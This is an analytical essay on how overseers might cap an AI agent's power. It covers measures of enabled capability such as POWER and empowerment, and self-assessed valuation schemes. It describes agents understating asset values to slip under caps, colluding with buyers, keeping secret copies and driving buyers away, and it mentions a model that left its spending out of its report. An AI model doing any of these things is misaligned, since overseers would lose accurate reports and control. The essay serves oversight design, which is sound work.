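*If AI Compute Is an Investable Asset, AI Agency Must Become Insurable* (2026), an opinion article in Insurance Journal, accepts that AI infrastructure can increasingly be valued using cash flow, utilization and residual value. It argues that agents need a different system, based on factors such as the authority people have delegated to them, the transactions they can make and how far a business depends on them. It contrasts a marketing department's writing assistant with an autonomous purchasing agent. If the two saved a company the same amount each year, an income appraisal would value them equally, even though only the purchasing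 agent can spend the company's money.

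## Measuring what an asset enables without knowing the agent's plans

An overseer doesn't need to know what an AI agent wants in order to estimate what an asset would let it do. An appraiser can consider many goals, one at a time, and estimate how likely the agent would be to achieve each one if it tried its best. The asset's gain for a goal is the difference it makes to that probability:

gain = *P*(success with the asset) − *P*(success without it)

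In this invented example, an agent might acquire some cash, a dataset of ship arrivals or a login to a hospital's medicine supply, and an appraiser estimates how much each would help with three goals. Cash helps a little with all three. It helps even with the third, because the agent could bribe a driver.

| | Cash | Dataset | Login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for doubling a shop's profit | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
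| Gain for halving a shop's late orders | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gain for stopping a hospital's medicine deliveries | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.20 |
| Average with weights 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.119 | 0.03 |
| Largest gain | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The appraiser could average an asset's gains across goals or take the largest. A more cautious appraiser might rank one asset above another only if it is at least as good for every goal. That rule can't rank any two of the assets here, because each asset is better than each of the others for at least one goal. All three methods require the gains, which the appraiser can estimate by testing the agent with and without the asset.

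### Averaging the gain over many goals

With equal weights, the login comes first. If the appraiser gives the hospital goal a weight of 5%, the login comes last, as it would if ranked by sale price. When the two shop goals share the remaining weight equally, the login comes first if the hospital goal's weight is above about 17.2%, and last if it is below about 16.7%. Two careful appraisers whose weights for the hospital goal differ by one percentage point could therefore put the login at opposite ends of the list.

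*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a formal measure called POWER, which averages over goals. The agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward at each step that depends on its current state. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. A reward *t* steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

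They start from average optimal value. The optimal value of a state, for a given goal, is the largest total reward the agent can expect to collect from there. Averaging this over a chosen distribution of goals gives one number for the state. The number has two faults as a measure of power. It credits the agent with the reward for the state it is already in, which the agent can't control. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the current reward and rescale the rest:

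POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's state, *V* is its optimal value, *R* is its reward and E is the average over goals. The result is a weighted average of the future rewards the agent could get. An appraiser could calculate this average with and without an asset and take the difference.

In one example, every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average value of such a number. An agent that can stay in whichever of two states it prefers has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, so the second option adds 1/6.

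The same reasoning gives *n*/(*n* + 1) for *n* options, so each extra option adds less than the one before, and the hundredth adds about 0.0001. An appraiser using these goals would find that the medicine login added almost nothing for a well-equipped agent, because that agent could nearly always find another option it liked almost as much.

POWER depends heavily on the distribution of goals, as Turner and colleagues point out. If the appraiser considers only a goal that rewards the shut-down state, that state has the highest POWER possible. To get around this, they take any distribution, swap the rewards among the states in every possible way, and prove that across the resulting distributions, a state with more options has more POWER at least as often as it has less. This supports a general claim about options but doesn't give an appraiser a figure for one login.

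Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems don't establish that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. One of his criticisms also applies to the POWER measure. He imagines replacing the single shut-down state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that agents will tend to enter it. With random rewards like those above, an agent in a ten-state Dreamland has a POWER of 10/11, compared with 2/3 for an agent outside that has two states to choose from. A sensible agent would probably treat all ten states as roughly equivalent, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to power.

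The table has this weakness too. If the appraiser lists ten kinds of shop instead of one, with the same gains for each, only one of the 21 goals concerns the hospital. Equal weights give that goal 1/21, or about 0.048, almost exactly the weight that put the login last. The ranking would reverse even though the appraiser never decided that hospitals matter less than shops.

Thorstad also argues that swapping rewards reveals little about how an agent will behave, because the agent acts on the goals it has. He gives the example of a person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Being able to swap those two values easily on paper doesn't mean the person came close to being a robber. He also notes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

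This criticism is weaker against a cap, because a cap limits what an agent could do, and setting one doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. The criticism still matters for the weights. If an overseer treats them as the probabilities that the agent has each goal, equal weights are a strong claim about the agent, not a neutral way to express ignorance. The overseer could instead weight each goal by the harm that achieving it would do. The average would then depend openly on a judgement about harm, which seems better than depending on how finely somebody divided up the shops.

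An average over badly chosen goals can still be useful. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) rewarded agents for finishing a task but penalised them for changing their ability to complete other tasks. In small grid worlds, the agents behaved cautiously even when the other tasks were random. But a grid world contains few things to affect, so a handful of random tasks may cover most of them. A random sample of real-world goals could easily include none that involve a hospital, for example.

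### Taking the largest gain

If the appraiser scores an asset by its largest gain for any goal, the goals don't need weights. The login scores 0.60 however many shops the appraiser adds to the list, and adding a goal can never lower an asset's score. An overseer who worries about one terrible use among many harmless ones would probably prefer the largest gain to an average.

Choosing goals for the list is difficult because almost any asset has a gain close to 1 for some goal. The token of Jack Dorsey's first tweet, for example, has a gain of 1 for the goal of owning that token. The list should therefore contain only goals that matter to the overseer, and they should matter about equally. Otherwise, a gain of 0.60 would matter more for some goals than for others. If the goals differ a lot in importance, the appraiser must multiply each gain by a measure of severity, which reintroduces the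 weights.

The largest gain also does not reflect how many goals an asset helps with. Cash scores lowest in the table, although it is the only asset that helps with all three goals. An asset that raised the chance of success by 0.60 for each of a hundred dangerous goals would score the same as the login.

Errors in the estimates push this measure upwards because it takes the largest gain across goals. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of achieving each of 20 goals, with or without an asset. The appraiser tests each goal three times with the asset and three times without. There is about a 90% chance that, for at least one goal, the agent will succeed at least two more times with the asset than without it. The appraiser would then record a gain in success rate of at least 0.67, although the true gain is zero. More tests per goal would reduce this error, but a longer list of goals would increase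 it.

### Requiring an asset to be at least as good for every goal

An appraiser who ranks one asset above another only if it is at least as good for every goal needs neither weights nor a measure of severity, but many pairs of assets will have no ranking. Tarsney (2025) works out the limits of this approach in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

Tarsney uses "lottery" for a set of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. An agent's power in a situation depends on which lotteries it can bring about by choosing a strategy. He defines four ways situation X can give an agent more power than situation Y, and proves what each implies about an agent with random goals. "Random" here means that the agent is as likely to favour one outcome as another, that it might have any goal, and that it isn't indifferent to everything.

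| Relation | Condition | Which an agent with random goals chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | X more often than Y |
| Interiority | X extends Y's set of lotteries in every direction | X, almost certainly |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | X at least as often as Y |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | X more often than Y |

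Inclusion is a more exact version of Carlsmith's argument that extra options can't make an agent's best outcome worse. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or compute might even satisfy interiority, though he admits that this idealises these resources. Usually, neither relation holds between two different assets, since an agent with the login can't do everything an agent with the cash can.

Relabelling outcomes makes more pairs of assets comparable, but it ignores which outcomes the agent controls, and a cap can't safely do that. Under permuted inclusion, a tool that lets an agent choose among five colours for a website counts as giving it more power than a login that only lets it choose whether a hospital gets its medicine.

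Tarsney then proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and also guarantee that agents with random goals will be at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. In a version of his proof with four outcomes, one asset lets an agent rule out any one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a 1/3 chance. Another asset lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with a 1/6 chance.

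| Agent's goal | Chance of success if it can rule one outcome out | Chance of success if it can make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one particular outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Get one particular outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agents that are easy to please prefer the power to rule out an outcome, while agents that are hard to please prefer the power to make one more likely. The asset a random agent will probably choose depends on which kind is more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of agents' goals.

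The result concerns predictions, which a cap doesn't need, and it doesn't rule out complete rankings. Tarsney mentions one based on the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. In the example, both assets get exactly the same score, about 0.646. An appraiser could use that figure, but it would be too low for some goals and too high for others. An overseer who wants a number for every asset has to assume something about which goals matter.

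Tarsney's exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. This helps little in setting a cap, because a cap should take effect long before an agent has that much power.

The every-goal rule is still useful for checking other measures. If one collection of assets is at least as good as another for every goal and better for some, it should score higher. Sale prices fail this check, because adding the login to an agent's holdings doesn't change their total sale price.

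### Testing an agent with and without an asset

The gains in the table are invented, but an appraiser can measure real ones by giving an agent the same tasks with and without an asset. Researchers already do this with skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent reads while it works.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, tested three models in each of three harnesses, a harness being the software that connects a model to its tools. They gave each of the nine combinations 87 tasks, with and without the relevant skills, and ran every task three times each way. That makes 4,698 runs. A program checked whether each run succeeded. Skills raised the success rate for all nine combinations, by between 4.6 and 19.5 percentage points. Four of the nine give an idea of the range:

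| Model and harness | Success without skills | Success with skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 24.1% | 43.7% | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 42.1% | 54.0% | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 13.4% | 24.5% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B in Codex | 2.3% | 6.9% | 4.6 |

The same skills were worth over four times as much to one combination of model and harness as to another, although a seller would presumably charge both the same. An appraiser therefore has to test the agent that will hold the asset, with the harness it will use. In every harness in this experiment, GPT-5.5 outperformed Qwen3.5-27B without the skills and also gained more from them.

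On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. For one task, scheduling exams, the skills recommended integer programming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex succeeded in all three runs without the skills, once with a simpler search method. With the skills, it ran out of time in all three runs. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills, and in one run it switched to a simpler method when its solver stopped.

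Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, considers an agent with a 50% chance of success whether or not it has a skill. In three runs with the skill and three without, it will do worse with the skill about 34% of the time. Across nine such combinations, the chance of at least one gain and at least one loss is about 95%. Many of the 87 tasks were probably much easier or harder for most combinations than a 50% chance of success implies, which leaves less room for chance. The average gains are more reliable because each is based on 261 runs with skills and 261 without.

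Cheng and colleagues told the agents to consult and use the skills, so the agents weren't really free to ignore a skill that hurt them. Such a skill therefore doesn't contradict the argument that extra options can't make things worse. An appraiser who wants to measure enabled capability should let the agent decide whether to use the asset, and should probably treat a negative gain as zero. However, Zhang notes that a skill's name and description can change an agent's behaviour even if it never opens the skill, so the agent may not ignore the asset completely.

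The choice of tasks also affects the result. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar comparison on 607 tasks, in which skills gave every model only a small average gain. An appraiser using these tasks could reach quite a different figure from one using the earlier set, without either making a mistake.

An asset's measured value may also include the effect of something else. An agent with a new tool often does more computation, so a simple comparison measures the tool and the extra computation together. Hajimiri and colleagues, cited by Zhang, found that the advantage of more elaborate web-browsing agents often vanished when they gave an ordinary agent 15 steps instead of 10 and simplified its view of each page. If a cap already counts processor time, an appraiser should give the agent the same amount of it with and without the asset. Otherwise the cap will count some of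 that time twice.

### Uses that nobody tests

An appraiser can only measure how much an asset helps with the goals on the list. If every test of the medicine login involves looking up stock levels, the appraiser will find that it saves the agent a little time. Repeating those tests won't show whether the agent could use the login to stop deliveries.

Some uses are hard to test even when the appraiser thinks of them. Nobody can let an agent try to cut off a real hospital, so the appraiser needs a realistic copy of the supplier's system, including the staff who might notice the attempt. The login could look more dangerous than it is if the copy has no staff, or harmless if the copy's security is unrealistically good.

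A few failures are also weak evidence that an agent can't do something. If an agent fails all three of its attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Estimates of what agents can do may also go out of date, as happened when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) offers a way to look for important assets without listing their uses. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. It is high if knowing the agent's action would help an observer predict the future, and zero if the same things would happen whatever the agent did. The method estimates empowerment from records of the agent's behaviour, without using information about goals or success.

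In one experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shopping website before it could use the administrator's panel. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits of empowerment on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The negative figure comes from the approximation used in the calculation. The method identified the login as important without being given a description of what an administrator can do.

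Agents sometimes score high on empowerment for the wrong reasons. Song and colleagues found that one model scored well on a set of Reddit tasks partly because it repeatedly left the test version of the site for the real one. In another test, small models scored higher than a large one because they made many kinds of invalid request and received many kinds of error message. The measure also omits influence over other people's beliefs and decisions, an asset that a cap would need to count.

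The more serious limitation for an overseer is that the estimate, like a record of past income, reflects only what the agent chose to do. The appraiser could prompt the agent to pursue varied goals while collecting the records, as Song and colleagues did, but would then have to choose goals again.

### Why the gains don't add up

A username and a password each do little without the other. In Song and colleagues' experiment, typing a valid username didn't score significantly higher than typing an invalid one, but typing a valid password did. They suggest this is because the agent typed the username first, and a valid username achieves nothing if the password is wrong.

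This is a problem for a cap that adds up separate gains. Suppose a username and password together would raise an agent's chance of stopping the deliveries by 0.60, but each is useless alone. Their separate gains add up to zero. Adding can also overstate the total. Suppose an agent with no other way to stop the deliveries held logins to two different systems, and each gave it a 0.60 chance. The sum would be 1.20, which is impossible for a probability. If the two attempts were independent, the true chance would be 1 − 0.4², or 0.84.

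In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested how well adding the separate gains from an agent's components predicts their combined gain. Liu ran all 32 combinations of five components on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The components included search tools and reflection, an instruction to assess progress after each step. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the agent's answers matched the correct ones. The last row adds the separate gains from tools and reflection to the score with neither.

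| Components | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.047 | 0.101 |
| Reflection only | 0.050 | 0.079 |
| Tools only | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Both | 0.212 | 0.441 |
| Both, as predicted by addition | 0.287 | 0.347 |

Adding the separate effects of reflection and tools overestimates the smaller model's score with both, because reflection got in the way of using the tools. The same method underestimates the larger model's score. Reflection alone made that model slightly worse, so an appraiser who tested it separately would have recorded a loss, but reflection with tools made the model better than tools alone.

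The larger model's scores are uncertain because they come from a single set of 100 questions. The smaller model's result is firmer because Liu repeated that test ten times, with tools alone averaging 0.233 and tools with reflection 0.193. These are old models, and the choice of components made almost no difference with the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of the tools' large gain is an artefact, because the tool component included the command for submitting an answer.

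Addition worked fairly well for the smaller model, where a formula that added a fixed amount for each component explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 combinations. That is mostly because one component, the tools, mattered far more than the rest. A cap would probably still work with small errors like those Liu found, but not if a username and a password were valued at zero when together they open a hospital's medicine supply.

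The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide the credit by averaging what each component contributes over every possible order of adding them. For the larger model, tools add 0.268 if they come first and 0.362 after reflection, so their share is 0.315. Reflection's share is 0.025, and the two shares add up to the full gain of 0.340. *AgentSHAP* (2025) applies this method to an agent's tools. An exact calculation requires testing every combination, more than a million for 20 assets, so *AgentSHAP* relies on sampling.

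Shapley values add up to the correct total, but an overseer could easily misread them. The username's share would be zero until the agent got the password, then jump to 0.30, so the overseer would have to revalue everything after each acquisition. The 0.30 share would also understate the effect of confiscation, because taking away either the username or the password removes the whole 0.60. If the overseer only wants to know how much the agent can do in total, it is simpler to test the agent with everything it holds and then with nothing.

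Some measures of power can be added across parts that don't affect one another. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes one for AI agents that would try to increase people's power without knowing their goals. It takes the probability that a person could achieve each of a wide range of possible goals, raises each probability to an exponent greater than 1, sums the results and takes the base-2 logarithm. With an exponent of 2, a person who can choose either of two outcomes for certain has 1 bit of power. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, can achieve each outcome with probability 1/2. The sum is then 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits.

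If a fully rational person can choose any of eight outcomes in one system and any of four in another, independent system, the person has 3 bits in the first and 2 in the second. The total is 5 bits, which matches the 32 possible combinations. An appraiser could apply this to an AI agent by adding up the bits for separate systems, but would still have to assess the username and password together.

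Counting outcomes this way treats them all as equally important. An agent that controls 20 light switches has 20 bits, while an agent that can only allow or stop a hospital's medicine deliveries has one. The appraiser would have to give some outcomes more weight than others to rank control of the deliveries above control of the switches.

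## Whether the agent can be made to declare an honest value

Testing an AI agent with and without each asset is slow, and someone has to choose the goals to test. An overseer could instead ask the agent what each asset is worth to it and try to penalize lying. Self-assessment, a scheme for taxing property, works this way. The owner names a price for an asset, pays tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. A low price saves tax, but the owner may lose the asset for less than it is worth to them.

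### Where the idea came from

*Henry George and Sun Yat-sen* describes a proposal that the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen made early in the twentieth century. Landowners would set the value of their own land and pay a tax on it that started at 1%. The government could buy any plot at the owner's figure, so an owner who set it too low risked losing the land.

The economist Arnold Harberger proposed a similar scheme at a conference in Chile in 1962. In *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America* (1965), he suggested that owners declare the value of their own property, that the government publish these values, and that each owner have to sell to any bidder willing to pay, say, 20% more. He thought the scheme would be self-enforcing and leave no room for corruption. Lawyers strongly disliked the forced sales. Harberger answered that someone who declares the price at which they would sell has no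 reason to refuse 20% more.

The law professor Saul Levmore developed the idea in 1982. Bell and Parchomovsky (2007), in *Taking Compensation Private*, explain that Levmore started from income tax, where people report their own income and large enough penalties discourage underreporting. For property, the forced sale would be the penalty, and the government could be one of the buyers.

Harberger and Levmore mainly wanted to raise revenue. Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, want property to pass to whoever can use it best, which owners often prevent by holding out for high prices. They would list nearly everything people own in a public register, at prices the owners choose. In a blog post, *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, Posner explains that you wouldn't value your house at one cent because somebody would buy it at that price.

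### The tax rate that makes honesty pay

Suppose an asset is worth *v* to its owner, who declares a price *p* and pays tax at a rate *t*. The owner doesn't know what the best outside offer will be, but *F*(*p*) is the probability that it will be below *p*. The owner sells for *p* with probability 1 − *F*(*p*), keeps the asset with probability *F*(*p*), and pays *tp* in tax either way. An owner who wants the most money on average will choose *p* to maximise:

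*p*(1 − *F*(*p*)) + *vF*(*p*) − *tp*

At the best price, a tiny change in *p* makes no difference. If *f*(*p*) is the probability density of offers at *p*, that condition is:

1 − *F*(*p*) − *t* + (*v* − *p*)*f*(*p*) = 0

For an honest owner *p* = *v*, so the last term disappears. Honesty therefore satisfies the condition when:

*t* = 1 − *F*(*v*)

The tax rate has to equal the chance that somebody else will pay *v*, what the asset is worth to its owner. If that chance is 30%, raising the price by $1 above *v* brings in an extra 30 cents on average and costs 30 cents in tax.

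Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, prove that honesty is then the owner's best choice. They point out that the owner in effect sells buyers a share of the asset equal to the chance of a sale, and buys a share *t* from the government at the same price. At the honest tax rate, declaring more than *v* makes the owner a net buyer at a price above *v*, and declaring less makes it a net seller at a price below *v*, so both are worse for the owner than declaring *v*.

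In this invented example, the asset is worth $7,000 to its owner, and the best outside offer is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10,000.

| Tax rate | Owner's best declaration | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8,500 | 15% |
| 10% | $8,000 | 20% |
| 30% | $7,000 | 30% |
| 50% | $6,000 | 40% |

No single rate makes every owner declare an honest value. At the 30% rate, an owner to whom the asset is worth $9,000 does best to declare $8,000. This error is in the wrong direction for a cap, because the owners who understate are those who get unusually high value from the asset.

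Posner and Weyl would accept some overstatement and set the tax below the honest rate, because a high tax discourages improvements. In their example, an owner could spend $75,000 to make an asset worth $100,000 more. A 30% tax would take $30,000 of the gain, so the owner wouldn't make the improvement.

### When nobody else can use the asset

The ship dataset from the earlier example is worth about $151,600 to an agent that sells delay forecasts. Suppose it is worth at most $2,000 to anyone else. Then no buyer will pay more than that, so for any higher declaration *F*(*p*) = 1 and the agent's payoff is *v* − *tp*. If there is any tax, the agent should declare as little above $2,000 as it can.

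The honest tax rate here is zero, since there is no chance that anyone will offer $151,600. But with no tax and no buyers, the agent loses nothing by declaring either $151,600 or $2,001. A cap gives it a reason to declare $2,001, because that leaves more room for other assets.

An agent could also drive buyers away, for example by deleting the notes that explain the dataset once it no longer needs them. Posner and Weyl consider such sabotage and argue that, if the tax is low enough, owners will ask more than an asset is worth to them and be glad to sell. That argument doesn't help here, because an agent that understates an asset's value to stay under a cap is trying to keep it.

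Posner and Weyl accept that the owner and the buyer may collude if there is only one plausible buyer. The owner declares a low price, and the buyer promises to pay more in any later purchase in return for a share of the tax saved. Posner and Weyl consider such deals unstable because the buyer is always tempted to take the asset at the low price. Two agents under caps might have more reason to keep a deal, since each could be using low prices to hide assets that the other could buy.

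Letting anyone buy at the declared price would also be dangerous. If an agent declared $50 for a login that controls a hospital's medicine supply, a criminal could force it to sell the login at that price. The overseer would probably have to be the only buyer.

### Letting the overseer buy

Taiwan tried a scheme in which only the government could force a sale. Taiwan Today reports that a 1954 law let the government tax urban land on its declared value and buy it at that value. Chang (2012), in *Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation*, studied the results up to 1977 and found that most landowners declared less than the market value, mainly because the chance of the government buying their land was much lower than it needed to be, given the tax rate, to make honesty their best choice.

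A small change to the formula shows why. If the government, or an overseer, buys with a fixed probability *q* whatever the declaration, the owner expects:

*qp* + (1 − *q*)*v* − *tp* = (1 − *q*)*v* + (*q* − *t*)*p*

The best declaration no longer depends on *v*. If *q* is less than *t*, the owner should declare as little as possible, and if *q* is greater, as much as possible. To encourage honesty, the overseer would have to be less likely to buy at higher prices, and it would need some idea of *v* to get the probabilities right. Sun's plan also required some idea of the land's real value because, according to another article in Taiwan Today, the government was to buy land if it found that the declared value was too low.

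A cap makes the problem worse because it punishes honesty. Suppose the agent with the ship dataset is under a $50,000 cap, there is no tax, and the overseer buys at the declared price with a probability of 10%. If the agent declares $151,600, it breaches the cap and has to sell the dataset for $2,000. If it declares $2,000, it expects:

0.1 × $2,000 + 0.9 × $151,600 ≈ $136,600

Understating is better for the agent whenever:

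*q* × $2,000 + (1 − *q*) × $151,600 > $2,000

This is true for every *q* below 1. Even if the overseer bought 99% of the time, the agent would expect about $3,500 from understating. An agent that didn't need the rest of its allowance could do better by declaring $50,000, which would just fit under the cap. At a *q* of 10%, that would raise its expected payoff to about $141,400.

### Penalties and certain purchase

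The overseer could add a fine *K* whenever it buys an asset and finds that the agent understated it. For honesty to be at least as good as declaring $2,000, the fine has to satisfy:

*K* ≥ $149,600 × (1 − *q*)/*q*

| Chance that the overseer buys and finds out | Smallest fine that removes the gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | about $14.8 million |
| 10% | about $1.35 million |
| 50% | $149,600 |
| 90% | about $16,600 |

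An agent under a $50,000 cap is unlikely to have $1.35 million. If its only other asset is $48,000 in cash, the most it can pay after selling the dataset is $50,000, and a fine of that size removes the gain only if the overseer catches about 75% of understatements. The overseer could instead fine the company that runs the agent. The company would then have a good reason to check declarations, but the fine would deter the agent only if the agent cared about the company's money.

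The overseer also has to find out that the declaration was false. Buying the dataset doesn't reveal this, since the dataset is worth only $2,000 to everyone else. The overseer would need its own estimate of what the agent could do with the data, and the declaration was meant to make that estimate unnecessary. Declarations might save work if the overseer tested a random sample of assets and accepted the agent's declarations for the rest, but the less often it tested, the larger the fine would have to be.

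Bell and Parchomovsky propose a penalty that doesn't require anyone to know the true value. It addresses the opposite lie, in which owners exaggerate the value of their land when the government wants to take it. If the government doesn't take the land, an owner who later sells it for less than the declared value must pay the difference. Someone who declares $300,000 and later sells for $210,000 owes $90,000.

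A cap could use the reverse of this rule. At a 10% discount rate, a dataset worth $2,000 over five years earns about $528 a year, so an agent that declared $2,000 would have to hand over any income from the data above that amount. It would gain little by understating, and the overseer wouldn't need to know its plans in advance. But the overseer would have to see the agent's income and work out how much came from the dataset, and the rule wouldn't limit uses that earn no money.

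If the overseer always bought at the declared price, the agent in the example would gain nothing by declaring $2,000, but it could profit by overstating values. It could buy a useless dataset for $2,000, declare it at $50,000 and make $48,000. An honest agent could never keep a tool it needed. Epstein (2014) argues in *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems* that self-assessment must "bite both ways", punishing overstatement as well as understatement. The overseer would therefore have to buy only the assets it believed the agent had undervalued, which again requires an estimate of their value.

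Agents could also leave assets out of their declarations. Under Posner and Weyl's scheme, anyone who found an unlisted item could take it for free or report it for a reward. Rewards might work for a login, because the supplier's staff could notice someone using it.

Honest declarations can also count the same value twice when assets work together. If a username and password are worth $10,000 together and nothing apart, losing either one costs the agent $10,000. An honest agent that had to price them separately would declare $10,000 for each, and $20,000 would count toward the cap. Posner and Weyl would let owners list such things as a single item. The legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell objects that an asset's value may also depend on what other people own, as a home's value depends on whether the house next door becomes a factory. She thinks their tax is unworkable in its present form because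 it neglects such connections.

### Assets that a purchase can't take back

All these calculations assume that the agent loses the asset when the overseer buys it. If the agent secretly keeps a copy of the dataset, it receives $2,000 and can still earn $151,600, so it is better off even if the overseer is certain to buy. Posner and Weyl discuss a similar problem, in which owners take their property abroad, and suggest charging them roughly the future tax the state would lose. An overseer can't charge for a copy it doesn't know about, but it could prevent copying by keeping the data on a server that the agent can query but not download from.

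Delay also makes a purchase by the overseer less effective. Suppose the overseer is certain to buy the dataset for $2,000, but only after a year. By then the agent has earned $40,000 from forecasts. At a 10% discount rate, that income and the later payment are worth about $38,200 today, so the agent still gains far more by understating the value than by declaring it honestly. Buying the medicine login after a day would be too late if the agent had used it to cancel deliveries in the first hour.

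### Agents that want something other than money

The honesty condition assumes the owner values every outcome in money and is risk-neutral, meaning it is indifferent between $100 for certain and a 50% chance of $200. A more cautious agent might declare a higher price to avoid losing the asset for too little. An agent that wants to close a port may refuse to give up the arrival times for any sum, and a fine will deter it only if losing money makes the port harder to close.

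An AI agent might also tell the truth because its developers trained it to, even when lying would benefit it. The calculations show which declaration the scheme rewards, and an overseer who relied on honesty when the scheme rewards lying would be trusting that training. That trust would sometimes be misplaced, since the OpenAI model that spent somebody else's test tokens left the spending out of its final report.

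Even an honest declaration covers only the uses the agent intends, so an agent could truthfully declare $400 for the medicine login.

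## Which measure a cap should use

An overseer who wants to cap an AI agent's power could choose among at least four rules:

1. Cap the total exchange value of what the agent holds.
2. Cap its total planned-use value.
3. Cap enabled capability, for example by limiting how far the agent's holdings raise its chance of achieving any goal on a list of harms.
4. Limit money by price, and restrict access, data and influence by kind.

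### Five agents under four rules

Five hypothetical agents each have cash and a dataset of ship arrivals that would sell for $2,000. Three of them also have an administrator's login.

| Agent | Cash | Plan for the dataset | Login and plan for it | Ruling the overseer wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock checker | $10,000 | Time its owner's orders | Medicine supply, to look up stock | Refuse |
| Bribe taker | $10,000 | Time its owner's orders | Medicine supply, to take $60,000 for early deliveries | Refuse |
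| Forecaster | $10,000 | Sell delay forecasts | Stationery catalogue, to look up stock | Allow |
| Saver | $55,000 | Time its owner's orders | None | Allow |
| Port blocker | $10,000 | Delay ships with false complaints | None | Refuse |

The overseer wants to refuse any agent that could easily do serious harm, whatever it plans. The medicine login lets its holder cut off a hospital, while the stationery login controls nothing important. The port blocker works near a port that holds a ship whenever someone files a safety complaint, whereas the ports near the other agents check complaints first.

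Both dollar caps are $50,000, and the appraiser knows every agent's true plans. The capability score is the largest gain, for any goal on the list, from having everything the agent holds rather than nothing. Its limit is 0.25. The list includes stopping a hospital's deliveries, but nobody thought to add closing a port. The limits by kind allow $50,000 in cash and saleable goods but no administrator logins or personal data.

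| Agent | Exchange value | Planned-use value | Enabled capability | Limits by kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock checker | $12,000, **wrong pass** | $11,540, **wrong pass** | 0.64, refused | Refused for its login |
| Bribe taker | $12,000, **wrong pass** | $71,140, refused | 0.64, refused | Refused for its login |
| Forecaster | $12,000, passes | $162,000, **wrong refusal** | 0.10, passes | **Wrong refusal** for its login |
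| Saver | $57,000, **wrong refusal** | $56,140, **wrong refusal** | 0.15, passes | **Wrong refusal** for its cash |
| Port blocker | $12,000, **wrong pass** | −$9,000, **wrong pass** | 0.10, **wrong pass** | **Wrong pass** |

The number of errors in each column means little, because a different five agents could make another rule look best. The comparison also favors enabled capability, since the overseer judges the agents by what they could do. The reasons each rule goes wrong are more useful.

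### Capping what the agent could buy

Anyone with an agent's financial records and a list of market prices can check its exchange value without knowing its plans. A cap on exchange value also limits how much the agent can buy at one time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a feedback loop in which more capable agents win better deals, spend the proceeds on computing power and become more capable still. The cap would probably slow this loop, because the agent couldn't save up for a large purchase. If Arbel and colleagues are right that an agent can recognise its dependence on resources, an agent near the cap would also have a reason to spend carefully.

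The stock checker and the forecaster both total $12,000, but only the stock checker could cut off a hospital. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, because any limit that stops one also stops the other.

A defender of market prices could reply that the rule was right to refuse the saver, because the saver could use its $55,000 to buy stolen administrator credentials for several companies, and no appraiser could test everything else the money could buy. That seems a good reason to limit money by its amount, but it doesn't justify recording a login's value as zero.

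### Planned-use value, and charging the higher of two figures

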